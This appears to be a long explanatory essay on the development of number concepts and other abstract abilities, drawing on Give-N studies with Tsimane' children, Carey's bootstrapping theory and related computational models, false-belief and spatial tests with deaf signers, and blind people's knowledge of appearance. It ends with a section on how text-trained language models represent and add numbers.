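Researchers usually follow children's progress with the Give-N task, which the psychologist Karen Wynn used in the early 1990s. They ask the child for a certain number of objects, such as toy fish. Barner describes the usual stages in *Language, procedures, and the non-perceptual origin of number word meanings*. At about two, children in the United States begin to memorise the count list and learn to point to one object for each word, but they may give any number of fish when someone asks for one. Then they learn to give one fish for "one" and more than one for other number words. They take another six to nine months to learn "two", then learn "three" and sometimes "four".

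At about three and a half or four, children grasp the cardinal principle, which is that the last word of a count gives the size of the set. They can then count out any number of objects up to the highest number they can recite. Researchers have found no regular stage at which children understand "five" or "six" but no higher number word.

Before this change, children do not seem to know what counting is for. They rarely count when someone asks them for a number of objects. If they have just counted six things correctly and a researcher asks how many there are, they start counting again or say a random number. Some repeat the last word of their count but still cannot hand over that many objects when asked.

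In *Children's learning of number words in an indigenous farming-foraging group*, Piantadosi, Jara-Ettinger and Gibson (2014) gave the task to 92 Tsimane' children aged 3 to 12. Each child had eight coins on a sheet of paper and moved some to another sheet. The table shows how many coins six of the children moved for each request.

| Highest word understood | Age | "1" | "2" | "3" | "4" | "5" | "6" | "7" | "8" |
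|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| "One" | 5 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| "Two" | 4 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 8 | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| "Three" | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 7 | 8 | 8 | 6 | 8 |
| "Four" | 7 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| All eight | 5 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |

Of the 92 children, 76% fitted one of the standard stages. When the researchers shuffled the answers among the children, only 32% did. Much of this difference came from children who got nearly everything right. Without them, the figures were 69% and 54%, still a larger gap than chance would explain. The researchers asked for each number only once, so a single slip could make a child seem to fit no stage.

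The Tsimane' children reached each stage two to six years later than children in the United States, Russia and Japan, but they too learned "one", "two" and "three" in turn before they understood the rest. If American three-year-olds go through these stages only because their minds are immature, a Tsimane' eight-year-old should be able to skip some. The stages therefore probably have more to do with the problem of learning what the words mean than with the learner's age.

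In *Verbal counting and the timing of number acquisition in an indigenous Amazonian group* (2022), Boni, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues studied 100 Tsimane' children aged 4 to 11 to find the cause of the delay. They checked for shyness by asking the children to name things such as friends and vegetables, and 89 of them named more than the examples they had heard. Few children could recite many number words, or give many objects correctly when asked, before they were about seven, which is roughly when they start school. Of the children tested, 59% knew the numbers better in Spanish than in Tsimane', probably because their schools teach them in Spanish. Tsimane' parents also speak to their young children for less than a minute per daylight hour, about a sixth as much as working-class parents in Boston. Boni and colleagues think schooling matters more than age, but older children have usually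 had more schooling, and the study could not fully separate the two.

Among the same children, those who could give up to four objects could usually recite about 15 number words. Those at earlier stages seldom got far beyond "three", and the researcher had counted that far to help them start. In the United States, by contrast, children often recite to ten before they understand "one". A child can evidently learn what the first few number words mean without knowing a long count list, but may need such a list to go further.

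### Giving meaning to an empty list

The psychologist Susan Carey gives the count list a central role in her explanation of how children acquire new number concepts, a process she calls bootstrapping (Carey, 2004). The child begins with two largely unrelated things. One is the count list, which at this stage is like a nursery rhyme. The child knows that "five" comes after "four" but not that five is more than four, let alone one more.

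The other is parallel individuation, the ability to track a few objects at once, which Carey thinks children use to give the first few number words a meaning. For each word, they store a model set in memory, such as {X} for "one" and {X, X} for "two". To decide whether there are two dogs in the yard, a child checks whether each dog pairs with an X in the model for "two" with nothing left over. This works only up to "three" or perhaps "four", because the child cannot hold a larger model in mind.

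At some point the child notices that moving from "one" to "two" in the rhyme, or from "two" to "three", goes with adding one object to the set. Carey calls this a "wild analogy", because the order of words in a rhyme and the sizes of sets are very different. The child then concludes that the pattern holds for the whole list, so that "four" means one more than three, "five" means one more than four, and so on. The words from "five" upwards, which had meant nothing to the child, all get a meaning at once.

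The rhyme has order but no quantities, and the small models have exact quantities but stop at three or four, so neither can express exactly seven. Carey (2014) answers Fodor by arguing that bootstrapping creates new mental resources and does not just rearrange old ones. If so, people owe the concept of exactly seven to a list of words, or something else with a fixed order, that they can memorise before they know what it means.

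### A program that learns to count

Critics complained that this account was too vague to test, so Piantadosi, Tenenbaum and Goodman (2012) turned a version of it into a computer model in *Bootstrapping in a language of thought*. The model searches for a short program that takes a set of objects and gives the right number word for it. It builds programs from operations that young children can plausibly perform, such as checking whether a set has exactly one, two or three items, taking an item out of a set, and moving to the next word in the count list. A program can also use itself as one of its steps (recursion).

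A child who understands only "one", "two" and "three" corresponds to a program with three separate rules, one for each size of set, and no answer for anything larger. The program for a child who has grasped the cardinal principle is shorter:

```
word(S) = "one"                           if S has exactly one item
word(S) = next( word( S minus one item )) otherwise
```

Here "next" gives the following word in the count list. For a set of three things on a table, the program runs like this:

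```
word({spoon, fork, cup})
= next( word({fork, cup}) )
= next( next( word({cup}) ))
= next( next( "one" ))
= next( "two" )
= "three"
```

The program removes objects until one is left, then moves up the list by one word for each object it removed. It works for any set as long as the list has enough words. None of the operations adds one to a number, so Piantadosi and colleagues did not build in the idea that every number has a next one. The "next" operation moves along a list of words and would work just as well on the days of the week.

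To choose between programs, the model uses Bayes' rule:

P(program | examples) ∝ P(examples | program) × P(program)

The last term favours short programs and imposes an extra penalty on recursive ones. Each example pairs a set of one to ten objects with a word. The words appear about as often as adults use them around small children, so "one" is very common and "nine" is rare. About a quarter of the examples have a randomly chosen word, because a child may misunderstand what an adult is talking about.

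In the main simulation, the penalty made recursive programs about 70 billion times less likely at the start. But the program with three rules has no rule for a set of five, so it gives each of the ten words a probability of 0.1. The recursive program gives "five" a probability of 0.775. Each correctly labelled large set makes the recursive program 7.75 times more likely relative to the three-rule program, and each wrongly labelled one makes it four times less likely. If the two programs were otherwise equally likely, about 20 examples with more than three objects would overcome the penalty.

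The model went through the same stages as children, learning "one", "two" and "three" in turn before changing to a program that covered the whole list. After 200 examples, the recursive program above had a probability of about 39%, the highest of some 11,000 candidates, and the next two most probable were longer or rearranged versions of it. This shows that a learner who starts without a rule for "one more" can learn such a rule from ordinary examples. It is weaker evidence about why children make the leap when they do, because the model's timing depended on the penalty, which the researchers chose. With no penalty, the model made the leap soon after learning "one", and with a much larger penalty it stayed at "four" for a long time.

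The model also differs from Carey's account in what triggers the leap. In the model, the leap comes from hearing larger numbers that the simple rules cannot explain, so a child who heard only "one", "two" and "three" would never make it. On Carey's account, such a child might notice the pattern in the small numbers alone. Rips, Asmuth and Bloomfield (2013), in *Can statistical learning bootstrap the integers?*, agree that the model reorganises its knowledge much as children do, but doubt that this is what Carey calls bootstrapping.

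*One is a dot, two is a pair, three is a trend*, by Das, Cheyette and colleagues, presents a newer model that is closer to Carey's idea. The learner makes the leap by noticing that the next word goes with one more object. A child who understands "one" and "two" has seen this match only once, and it could be a coincidence. "Three" provides a second case, which is enough to suggest a rule. This would explain why even much older Tsimane' learners do not make the leap straight after "two".

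Das and colleagues also cite a training experiment in which extra practice at counting small sets helped children grasp the cardinal principle sooner. The 2012 model predicts no such benefit for children who already understand "one" to "three", because they can already explain every example the practice gives them. The result only moderately favours Carey's version. The newer model chooses among just 75 possible number systems that the researchers wrote out in advance, including the stages seen in children, so it shows that her mechanism could work but not that children use it.

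### Numbers that start again after nine

Suppose twins named Fran and Jan can recite "one" to "nine" and understand "one", "two" and "three". Both notice that each word in the list means one more object than the word before. Fran then learns to count normally, but a parent teaches Jan a system that repeats in a circle, like the hours on a clock. Jan says that a plate of ten cookies has "none", and that plates of eleven and twenty-one cookies both have "one".

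*Giving the boot to the bootstrap* (Rips, Asmuth and Bloomfield, 2006) uses this story to argue that bootstrapping cannot give children the natural numbers. Jan is still following the rule she discovered, because she moves to the next word whenever someone adds a cookie. The rule does not determine which word follows "nine" or whether the list ever returns to its beginning. To exclude Jan's system, a child would also have to know that the first number does not come after any other, that no two numbers have the same next number, and that the sequence contains nothing else. These conditions define the natural numbers, so on this view a child who knew them would already have the concept and would not need bootstrapping.

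Margolis and Laurence (2008), in *How to learn the natural numbers*, reply that Jan did not start with the knowledge children have before they discover the rule. Children have already learned from many examples that "one" means exactly one, and someone who knows this cannot use the word for eleven cookies. Jan seems to satisfy the rule only because the story leaves open what "one" meant to her at the start.

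In *Do children learn the integers by induction?* (Rips, Asmuth and Bloomfield, 2008), the critics answer that children often revise what words mean. A child may at first use "shoe" only for shoes that nobody is wearing, and later for worn shoes too. The critics also offer a version of the story in which "one" to "nine" keep their ordinary meanings but "ten" to "nineteen" form a loop, so that "ten" means ten, twenty, thirty and so on. Each word still means one more than the word before it.

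Some children think that numbers start again. A six-year-old told a researcher that numbers go up to "million and ninety-nine" and then return to zero. When the researcher suggested a million one hundred, the child replied, "I wish there was a million and one hundred, but there isn't."

A different reply is that the 2012 model allows loops but makes them unlikely, because a looping program is longer than the ordinary one and predicts the wrong words for large sets. When Piantadosi and colleagues labelled the examples so that the numbers started again after "five", the model learned that system instead, so neither the natural numbers nor loops are built in. However, they admit that they take the list itself for granted and that the model does not explain how children learn that "next" always leads to a new word. They suggest that a child who has met a new word 50 times in a row would expect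 another. This is plausible, but they did not test it.

Carey (2008), in *Math Schemata and the Origins of Number Representations*, rejects a related criticism from Rips and colleagues, who contrasted theories that build number "bottom-up", from small sets, with the "top-down" origin they prefer, in more abstract knowledge. Carey considers this a false choice and says that some of the theories they attack are detailed versions of the top-down view. Presumably this is because the list used in bootstrapping gives children a structure before they know what its words mean.

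The objection is much stronger against the claim that bootstrapping explains how a child learns that numbers go on forever than against the claim that it explains how a child learns exact numbers such as seven. Bootstrapping does not explain the first. But as Margolis and Laurence point out, a person can have the concept of exactly seven without knowing that numbers go on forever. Even in the revised story, Jan can count seven cookies and use "seven" for no other quantity. Bootstrapping could therefore account for the exact numbers within a person's count list, which are the only ones that matter in the experiments with pebbles, spools and coins. *Seven does not mean natural number* replies that the critique underestimates what children have achieved when they learn the meanings of number words.

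### What children still do not know

Children who can hand over seven objects on request may not yet know that eight is exactly one more than seven, or that every number has a successor (a next number). Barner argues that they begin with a "blind" procedure in which they say the number words in order, hand over one object with each, and stop at the word they heard. They can pass the Give-N task this way without knowing either fact.

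Researchers disagree about when children learn this. Carey and others have held that children learn it along with the cardinal principle. Barner thinks they work it out only after years of counting, by about age six. Rips and colleagues likewise say children discover that there are infinitely many numbers two or three years after they learn what the first number words mean. English does not make this easy, because its number words become fully regular only after many special cases.

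If Barner is right, children do not yet understand the full meaning of all the numbers when they suddenly succeed on the Give-N task. They might draw the analogy that Carey describes later, or they might learn how large numbers are related by using them, without generalising from small ones. Pitt and colleagues found that Tsimane' people who could count higher also understood the principles of counting better, which fits the idea that understanding grows with practice. Das and colleagues try to keep Carey's leap by adding later stages to it. In their model, the new number system is inefficient at first, and the learner has to improve it before working out what happens when someone adds one object.

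Barner also has a different view of what children are trying to explain. People can see that a basket of fruit contains separate pieces, so they expect it to hold a definite number, but they need counting to find that number because their sense of quantity is too vague. On this account, children learn "one", "two" and "three" much as they learn the difference between singular and plural, and they learn the larger numbers from the counting procedure itself rather than building them out of small sets or estimates.

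### Are people born with exact numbers?

Gelman and Gallistel proposed in 1978 that children have an inborn set of ordered mental symbols, which work much like a count list. On this view, children learn to count by matching the words to these symbols. *Core Knowledge, Language, and Number* (Spelke, 2017) describes supporting evidence from Gelman's studies, in which children accepted that a count could begin with any item but objected when someone skipped an item or counted it twice. Some used their own number list in a fixed order before they had learned the usual one.

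Children's slow progress on the Give-N task is a problem for this theory. A child who already had an inner count list should quickly match the spoken one to it, yet children may recite number words for a year or more before they know what most of them mean. Spelke doesn't consider this a refutation, because children could already have the concepts but have trouble connecting words to them. The strict rules children follow when they count aren't decisive evidence either, since children can also follow the rules of a game without knowing its purpose.

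In 2008, Leslie, Gelman and Gallistel proposed a simpler version, which O'Shaughnessy and colleagues summarise as an inborn concept of one and an inborn rule, S(x) = x + 1, that produces all the other numbers. This would explain how finite experience can lead to infinitely many numbers, which bootstrapping explains least well. But if Barner's account of the evidence is right, children who can already count out seven objects still need years to learn that every number has a successor, and an inborn rule makes that delay harder to explain.

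Laurence and Margolis take a position between this theory and Carey's. They suggest that people are born with exact concepts only for one, two, three and perhaps four, which a simple network of brain cells could provide. In their example, two objects activate a detector for "two", which switches off the detector for "one". The detector for "three" needs more input before it responds. Children attach the first few number words to these concepts and generalise from them much as Carey describes. Body parts or written marks could serve the same purpose as words.

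Spelke thinks that both the inborn-number theory and Carey's give counting too large a role. In her account, people combine two older systems that they share with other animals. One is the approximate number system, which is present at birth. Newborns who had heard sequences of 4 or 12 syllables looked longer at a picture with the same number of objects, although they could not tell 4 from 8. The other recognises objects as members of a kind, such as dogs or cups. Language brings the two together in phrases like "two dogs", which specify both a kind and a number. Children would then acquire exact number while learning to talk, without lessons in counting.

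O'Shaughnessy and colleagues argue instead that exact numbers are a cultural invention. If biology supplied them, they should appear in every society, at about the same age and in much the same form. The Tsimane' delay does not fit this expectation, and neither do the Pirahã or the Xilixana of Brazil. The Xilixana used the word *yalami* for anything more than two. When they told John Peters, a missionary who lived with them, that a village had *yalami* people, he could not tell whether there were 16 or 80.

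Some of their evidence is weaker. Yoruba, a West African language, expresses 45 as three twenties minus ten minus five. They find this surprising if the mind builds numbers by repeatedly adding one. But this shows how people name numbers, and whoever devised the name must already have had an exact idea of 45. Variation in the age at which children show they understand numbers also doesn't rule out an inborn basis, because children might need to hear number words before they can express what they know.

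### What should people without number words be able to do?

These theories lead to different expectations about people like the Pirahã and the Nicaraguan homesigners.

| Account | What a person without number words should have |
|---|---|
| Gelman and Gallistel | All the exact number concepts, without names for them |
| Laurence and Margolis | Exact concepts up to three or four, and larger ones only with other symbols |
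| Carey | The ability to track three or four objects and estimate larger sets |
| Spelke | Exact number concepts if the person knows a full language |
| Barner | A sense that every set has an exact size, but no way to tell what it is |
| O’Shaughnessy and colleagues | Only as much exact number as the culture has invented or borrowed |

Barner's account fits the homesigners' behavior well. They knew that taking one object from a box of twenty changed the number, but usually could not work out the new number. Carey's theory can also accommodate this if people can understand that two sets match exactly without having a concept for each size. Her theory also fits the behavior of the Tsimane' adults who could not match more pebbles than they could count.

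Spelke's theory fits the homesigners better than the Pirahã. The homesigners had no conventional language, so she would expect them to lack large exact numbers. The Pirahã have a full language but were no better than the homesigners at remembering large sets. Spelke could reply that the Pirahã had the concepts but no easy way to remember a particular number. Also, in her account children learn partly from number words, so it is unclear how strongly it predicts success for speakers of a language without them.

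Carey expects almost the same results for large sets as Laurence and Margolis do. They disagree about whether a person who can keep track of three objects has a concept of three, and showing that someone can match three spools cannot settle that. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues add that it would be odd for people to be born with a concept of one when the Pirahã have words for vague quantities but none for "one". However, a language need not have a word for every concept its speakers have.

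Gelman and Gallistel can explain failures on memory tasks in the same way as Spelke. The speed of learning is a better test of their theory that number concepts are inborn. If an older child already has the concepts, he should learn their names quickly. One eight-year-old Tsimane' boy with three years of schooling gave three coins when asked for "three" or "four", and four when asked for "five". But he may have attended school irregularly and heard few number words at home. To use cases like his as evidence against the theory, researchers would need to record how often children hear each number word before they learn it.

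## Which other abstract abilities depend on access to language?

Exact number might be a special case, because children learn it using a memorised list of words, and few other abstract ideas come with such a list. But people who grow up without a conventional language also do badly at some tasks that involve no counting. Deaf adults in Nicaragua failed to predict what someone with a mistaken belief would do, and deaf children in Istanbul had trouble finding the same position in two identical boxes. By contrast, people born blind have full access to language but not to sight, and they still know a lot about how things look.

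### Predicting someone else's mistake

A false-belief test checks whether a person understands that others can believe something untrue and will act on it. In the best-known version, Sally puts a marble away, someone moves it while she is out, and a child has to say where Sally will look for it. Most people develop this understanding at about age four, according to Scientific American.

People who have no conventional language can't follow a spoken story. In *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding*, Gagne and Coppola (2017) therefore let participants make a mistake themselves and then predict whether someone else would make it too. They tested four Nicaraguan homesigners aged 26 to 35, probably the same four who took Spaepen's number tests, since Coppola worked on both studies and the ages fit. They compared the homesigners with six deaf adults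 who had helped create Nicaraguan Sign Language as children at a school in Managua around 1980, and with eight hearing adults who had spoken Spanish from birth but had little or no schooling.

Each participant saw plates holding one, two and four cookies and chose the best plate. Everyone chose the four cookies, tried one and found that they were convincing fakes. After that, everyone preferred the plate of two. Then a member of the research team came in, pretending not to know about the fakes, and participants earned a little money each time they correctly predicted this person's choice. To pass, they had to predict the plate of four.

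The other test used a matchbox with a key inside. Participants first matched the box with something to light, such as a candle, then found the key and matched the box with a lock. They passed if they predicted that the newcomer would choose the thing to light.

| Test | Homesigners | First signers | Unschooled Spanish speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saying which picture another person sees | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 8 of 8 |
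| Saying what an outdated photograph shows | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 7 of 7 |
| Fake cookies | 0 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 4 of 8 |
| Key in the matchbox | 0 of 4 | 1 of 6 | 3 of 8 |

In the photograph test, a researcher took an instant photo of a toy duck, laid the photo face down and put a truck where the duck had been. All the homesigners knew the photo would show the duck, so they could keep an earlier scene in mind after it had changed. They were also about as good as the other groups at working out which side of a mug or toy truck a person opposite them could see, so their difficulty seems to have been with beliefs in particular.

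The homesigners always predicted the choice they themselves now knew to be right, the two real cookies or the lock. But people who thought the researcher wanted the right answer instead of a prediction would have made the same errors. Gagne and Coppola tried to prevent this misunderstanding with practice rounds in which participants predicted which sticker the newcomer would like, and earned nothing if they wrongly assumed the newcomer shared their taste.

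They also mention that deaf people often find that hearing people know things they don't, and may therefore overestimate what hearing researchers know. A homesigner who assumed that the newcomer already knew about the fakes would have predicted the plate of two. But the deaf signers had presumably had the same experience with hearing people, and half of them passed the cookie test.

Chance could also explain the result, since there were only four homesigners. Seven of the 18 participants passed the cookie test. If access to language made no difference, there would be about an 11% chance that all four homesigners were among the 11 who failed. Half the Spanish speakers also failed, although they had grown up with words like "think" and "know". Gagne and Coppola suggest that schooling and contact with unfamiliar people may also matter. If so, the homesigners may have failed partly for reasons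 other than their lack of a language.

Earlier research on Nicaraguan Sign Language strengthens the case for language. In *Language promotes false-belief understanding* (2009), Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas compared the first signers with younger people who had learned the language from them. Their test, a picture story about two boys and a toy that changes place, required little language. The younger signers passed more often, despite having had fewer years to observe other people. They also used more mental-state verbs when describing videos. Over the next two years, the first signers were exposed to more of these verbs and improved, though not on every kind of false-belief test. Five of them later took part in Gagne and Coppola's study, where they did no better on the cookie and matchbox tests than they had ten years before.

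Deaf children whose hearing parents do not sign are also late to pass false-belief tests, even tests that require very little language. *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning* reports that vocabulary predicted these children's success, as did understanding sentences in which one statement sits inside another, such as "Sally thinks the marble is in the basket". The evidence from deaf young adults is less clear. In one study described in the review *Deafness, Hearing Loss and the Development of Mental State Reasoning Skills*, the age at which participants had learned to sign did not predict their scores on more advanced tests. But the tests were probably in writing, so they may partly have measured reading.

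### If infants can do it, why can't adults?

The main objection comes from research with infants. Geren, Snedeker and Shafto (2017) point to studies in which infants and toddlers seem to represent what others have in mind. These studies usually measure where a child looks or whether the child tries to help, so they require no spoken answer. If a child who cannot yet talk understands false beliefs, language is not necessary for that understanding, and the homesigners must have failed for some other reason.

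But the infant results are open to other explanations. An infant might expect a person to reach for the place where she last saw a toy without thinking that she is wrong about anything. Attempts to repeat some of the experiments have also failed. Infants may have an early, automatic sense of what others have seen, which language helps people use to make deliberate predictions. Researchers could test this by recording where adult homesigners look while watching the kind of scene shown to infants. If the homesigners looked where a mistaken person was about to reach but still predicted the wrong plate of cookies, their difficulty would lie in using knowledge they already had.

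### Finding the same shelf

In *Spatial language facilitates spatial cognition*, Gentner, Özyürek and colleagues (2013) found that deaf children in Istanbul found spatial relations such as "on" and "under" surprisingly hard to learn, even though people can see them. The children could not hear enough to learn Turkish, and their parents had not exposed them to a sign language.

The researchers first showed short films to five of these children, whose average age was four years and eight months, and to ten slightly younger hearing children. In one film, a toolbox moves onto the roof of a school bus. The deaf children described movement as often as the hearing children did, for example by pointing at the box, tracing its path and pointing at the bus. But only 3% of their gesture sentences showed where one thing ended up in relation to another, compared with 28% of the hearing children's spoken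 sentences. The hearing children expressed such relations only in words, never in gestures, even though hands seem well suited to showing a box on a bus.

Another experiment tested whether the lack of spatial words was associated with poorer spatial reasoning. It compared 13 deaf children, only two of whom had seen the films, with 13 hearing children. Each child faced two identical boxes, each with three shelves and a card on every shelf. A researcher showed the child which card in the first box had a star on its back, and the child had to find the starred card on the same shelf of the second box. The cards were plain in half the trials and patterned in the other half, where the card that matched the first box's starred card was always on the wrong shelf.

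| Measure | Deaf children | Hearing children |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the card, plain cards | 45% | 74% |
| Finding the card, patterned cards | 42% | 54% |
| Remembering the shelf in the first box | 64% | 87% |

The deaf children were on average eight months older, and the researchers had matched the two groups on a puzzle about fitting shapes together, so a general weakness in spatial thinking is unlikely to explain the gap. The deaf children also had much longer to practise. Even when they remembered the right shelf in the first box, they found the card in the second box only 46% of the time, compared with 67% for the hearing children and 33% for guessing.

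Gentner and colleagues do not claim to have proved that missing words caused the difference. Without a shared language, the deaf children had also missed many other chances to learn. An earlier experiment with hearing preschoolers, published by Gentner and Jeffrey Loewenstein in 2005, gives better evidence about cause. Children did much better at the same game if the researcher said "I'm putting it at the top" instead of "I'm putting it here". They still did better a few days later, when nobody used the spatial words. Since the children differed only in what they had heard, the words must have helped.

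A 2010 study by Pyers, Senghas and others found a similar pattern among Nicaraguan signers. The younger signers described positions more consistently than the first signers did, and were better at finding a hidden object after losing their sense of direction. Signers who marked left and right consistently tended to do best at finding the object. Pyers says in National Geographic's *New Nicaraguan sign language shows how language affects thought* that these skills depend crucially on language, whichever language a person speaks. But all these adults knew a language and may have used it silently during the task, so the result cannot show that the task is impossible without one.

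One deaf boy who had reached 13 with almost no language could not find his way after being turned around, or show in gesture that a cat was on top of a dog. Yet he could show how many objects a scene contained. Gentner and colleagues suspect that words for fixed positions are unusually hard to invent. Such words often develop slowly from other words. The Swahili word *mbele* first meant "breast", then the front of something, then "in front of" and finally "before".

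### What people born blind know about animals

Research has shown that blind people can understand more about colour than John Locke thought possible. He believed that no explanation could make a blind person understand it, and that someone told that marigolds are yellow might repeat this but think "yellow" described how the flower feels. Yet Kelli, a blind four-year-old whom Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman studied in the 1980s, knew that people can perceive colour only with their eyes. *Learning about color from language* (Liu, van Paridon and Lupyan, 2025) reports that many blind adults also link colours with much the same adjectives as sighted people do, such as red with "hot".

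Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, studied how blind people learn what animals look like. They gave 20 adults blind from birth and 20 sighted adults the names of 30 animals on cards and asked them to sort the cards by shape, skin texture and colour. They compared how often each group put each pair of animals in the same pile. They also measured how easily sighted people could put each property into words, using an index that is higher when people use fewer words and agree on them.

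| Property | Agreement between blind and sighted (correlation) | Ease of description |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.81 | 0.11 |
| Skin texture | 0.77 | 0.17 |
| Colour | 0.35 | 0.47 |

Blind people knew least about animals' colour, although it is the easiest of the three features to describe. If they learned mainly by remembering descriptions, they should have known most about it. Kim and colleagues concluded that blind people mostly infer an animal's appearance from the kind of animal it is. For example, a person who knows that a robin is a bird can infer that it has feathers and wings, but not that its breast is red.

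However, people don't necessarily mention a property often just because it is easy to describe. Sighted speakers have little reason to tell each other that polar bears are white. Ostarek, Van Paridon and Montero Melis (2019) analysed collections of text and argued that sighted people's language does not help blind people learn the typical colours of animals. If they are right, blind people could learn mainly from descriptions and still know little about animal colours.

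The blind participants' mistakes are better evidence that they inferred what animals look like. Half of them said that a hippo has fur, and 30% said the same of an elephant. It is unlikely that anyone had told them that hippos are furry, but fur is a reasonable guess about a mammal. When asked which of a parrot, an ostrich and a giraffe has the most different shape, most blind participants chose the giraffe, the only one that is not a bird. Most sighted participants chose the parrot, presumably because the other two have long necks and legs.

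### Inference or patterns in language?

Lewis, Zettersten and Lupyan (2019), in *Distributional semantics as a source of visual knowledge*, replied that language could supply much of this knowledge without any inference. They used simple computer models that learn word meanings by predicting which other words appear nearby. The models had no visual input and no built-in means of reasoning, but the similarities they found between animal names partly matched how both blind and sighted people had sorted the cards. The models also learned which animals belong to the same biological groups. Even if blind people do infer that ostriches have feathers from the fact that ostriches are birds, they may have learned that fact from patterns in language.

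In *Inference is key to learning appearance from language* (2019), Kim and colleagues replied that they had never meant to deny that language is an important source, but disagreed about how people use it. Blind and sighted people agreed more with each other than with the models on every property, and the models made mistakes that no person made, such as assigning feathers to goldfish. This is good evidence that people do something these models did not, but the models were simple, so it does not show that tracking patterns in language could never produce the same knowledge.

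Later research has moved from animals to manufactured objects, whose makers choose their colours for a reason. In *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, Hauptman, Keil and colleagues (2025) asked 19 blind and 59 sighted adults how many colours various objects were likely to have. Both groups expected a book of fairy tales to have more colours than an instruction manual, and the difference was equally large in both groups. One blind participant explained that colours "grab a kid's attention". Participants may also have remembered hearing that children's books are colourful. But across all the objects, blind people's answers closely followed other people's ratings of how useful many colours would be for each object, as one would expect if they were reasoning from its purpose.

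Hauptman and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which only half the blind participants said that bananas are yellow, while all the sighted ones did. But the blind participants knew that two stop signs are more likely to share a colour than two cars are. They understood the purpose colour can serve, even though they hadn't learned the colours of many objects. Blind people may also make little use of the colour facts they do know. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People’s Conceptual Representations* describes a study in which most blind participants could name the colours of fruits and vegetables but did not use colour to sort them.

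### Tools, labels and second-hand facts

Ünal and Papafragou (2016) distinguish two ways language might affect thought. Language may make some categories stand out more, or it may give people an extra way to represent what they perceive. Number words fit the second description best, as a tool for holding information.

Spatial words seem to work more as labels that draw attention to a relation. In the game with the boxes, the shelves are always in view, but the child has to notice that the card's position matters, not its pattern. In *Language as cognitive tool kit* (2016), Gentner argues that relations are generally hard to learn and that words for them help people learn them. A label can also help with memory. The deaf children in Istanbul were worse both at remembering the shelf and at finding the matching one.

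The ability to understand false beliefs is harder to classify. Nobody can see a belief, so a verb like "think" may draw a child's attention to beliefs they would otherwise miss. A sentence such as "Sally thinks the marble is in the basket" may also help the child keep a false statement in mind without accepting it. Or conversation may matter more than any particular word, because in conversation people constantly find out that others know and believe different things. The studies of deaf children and Nicaraguan signers fit all three explanations, since people with more language usually have more conversation too.

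Language mainly supplies facts about colour at second hand. A sighted person can learn that flamingos are pink by looking at one, so only someone who cannot see depends on language for that fact. The studies of blind people therefore show how far language can replace sight as a source of knowledge, while the studies of homesigners show what people fail to develop when they lack language but still have their other sources.

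None of these people learned from language alone. The homesigners could see, and had spent decades living and working with other people. The blind adults could hear and touch. Many had probably stroked a dog and held a feather, so they knew what feathers feel like when they inferred that an ostrich has them. Colour can't be felt or heard, but the blind participants could still draw on their experience of heat, children and trying to get someone's attention when reasoning about it.

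## What do models trained on text learn about number?

Language models come closer than any person to learning about number from language alone. Researchers have found that these models contain exact methods for adding numerals, a running count of the characters in a line, and a number scale that spaces small numbers farther apart than large ones. Some of this resembles human estimation, but much of the resemblance probably comes from how people write numbers and how often they mention them.

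Small models that could recite the numbers to 100 and count up to 50 items could not count 51. In 2026 a leading model worked out the number words of invented languages from a few dozen examples, but developers no longer train such models on text alone.

### Predicting the next token

A text-only model learns from writing split into tokens, which can be words, parts of words, digits or whole numbers. At each point in the text, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training adjusts the model's parameters so that the token that actually came next gets a higher probability. After "a spider has", for example, a model should come to favour "eight", though it has never seen a spider. Text is also full of sums, prices, dates and recipes, and a model predicts these better if it captures their regularities.

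The leading systems of 2026 learn from more than text. Many also learn from images, and developers train them further by rewarding correct answers. A model can learn from a reward whether its own attempt succeeded, which it cannot learn from ordinary text. Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026) write in *Nothing from Something* that some models that prove theorems produce and check their own training data.

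In September 2026, 25 Fields Medal winners, including Terence Tao, acknowledged in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* that AI can now solve major mathematical problems. But this success comes from a mixture of training methods, so it is weak evidence of what text contributes. Smaller models that researchers can inspect internally or train themselves provide better evidence.

### Numbers on a helix

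*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) examines how three text-only models add whole numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% of the 10,000 possible sums right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama3.1-8B 98.0%.

A model represents each token internally as a long list of numbers, 4,096 of them in GPT-J. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that nine quantities capture most of what GPT-J uses when it adds a number a. One is a itself, and the others are a cosine and a sine for each of four periods, T:

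a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

Each cosine and sine pair places the number on a circle, like an hour on a clock face. On the circle with period 10, the numbers 6, 36 and 96 share a position because they have the same last digit. The circle with period 2 has one position for even numbers and one for odd. The linear part, a, stretches the circles along a line into a helix, the shape of a coiled spring.

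To add two numbers, the model can rotate one by the angle of the other. This is how it would work for 36 + 59:

| Period | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Sum of the angles | Number at that angle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 540°, the same position as 180° | 5, the last digit |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 95 |

A model could do this rotation with ordinary multiplication and subtraction, using identities such as

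cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the models do something like this but could not isolate the step. They have better evidence that the models use the helix. They gave GPT-J a sum, replaced its internal representation of the first number with that of a different number, and measured how far this pushed the model towards the new answer. A representation rebuilt from the helix alone had 86% of the effect of the real one, compared with 37% for one rebuilt from a polynomial curve.

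The helix captured less of what GPT-J uses to divide by five or multiply by 1.5. The evidence that Llama3.1-8B adds by rotation is also weaker than the evidence for the other two models.

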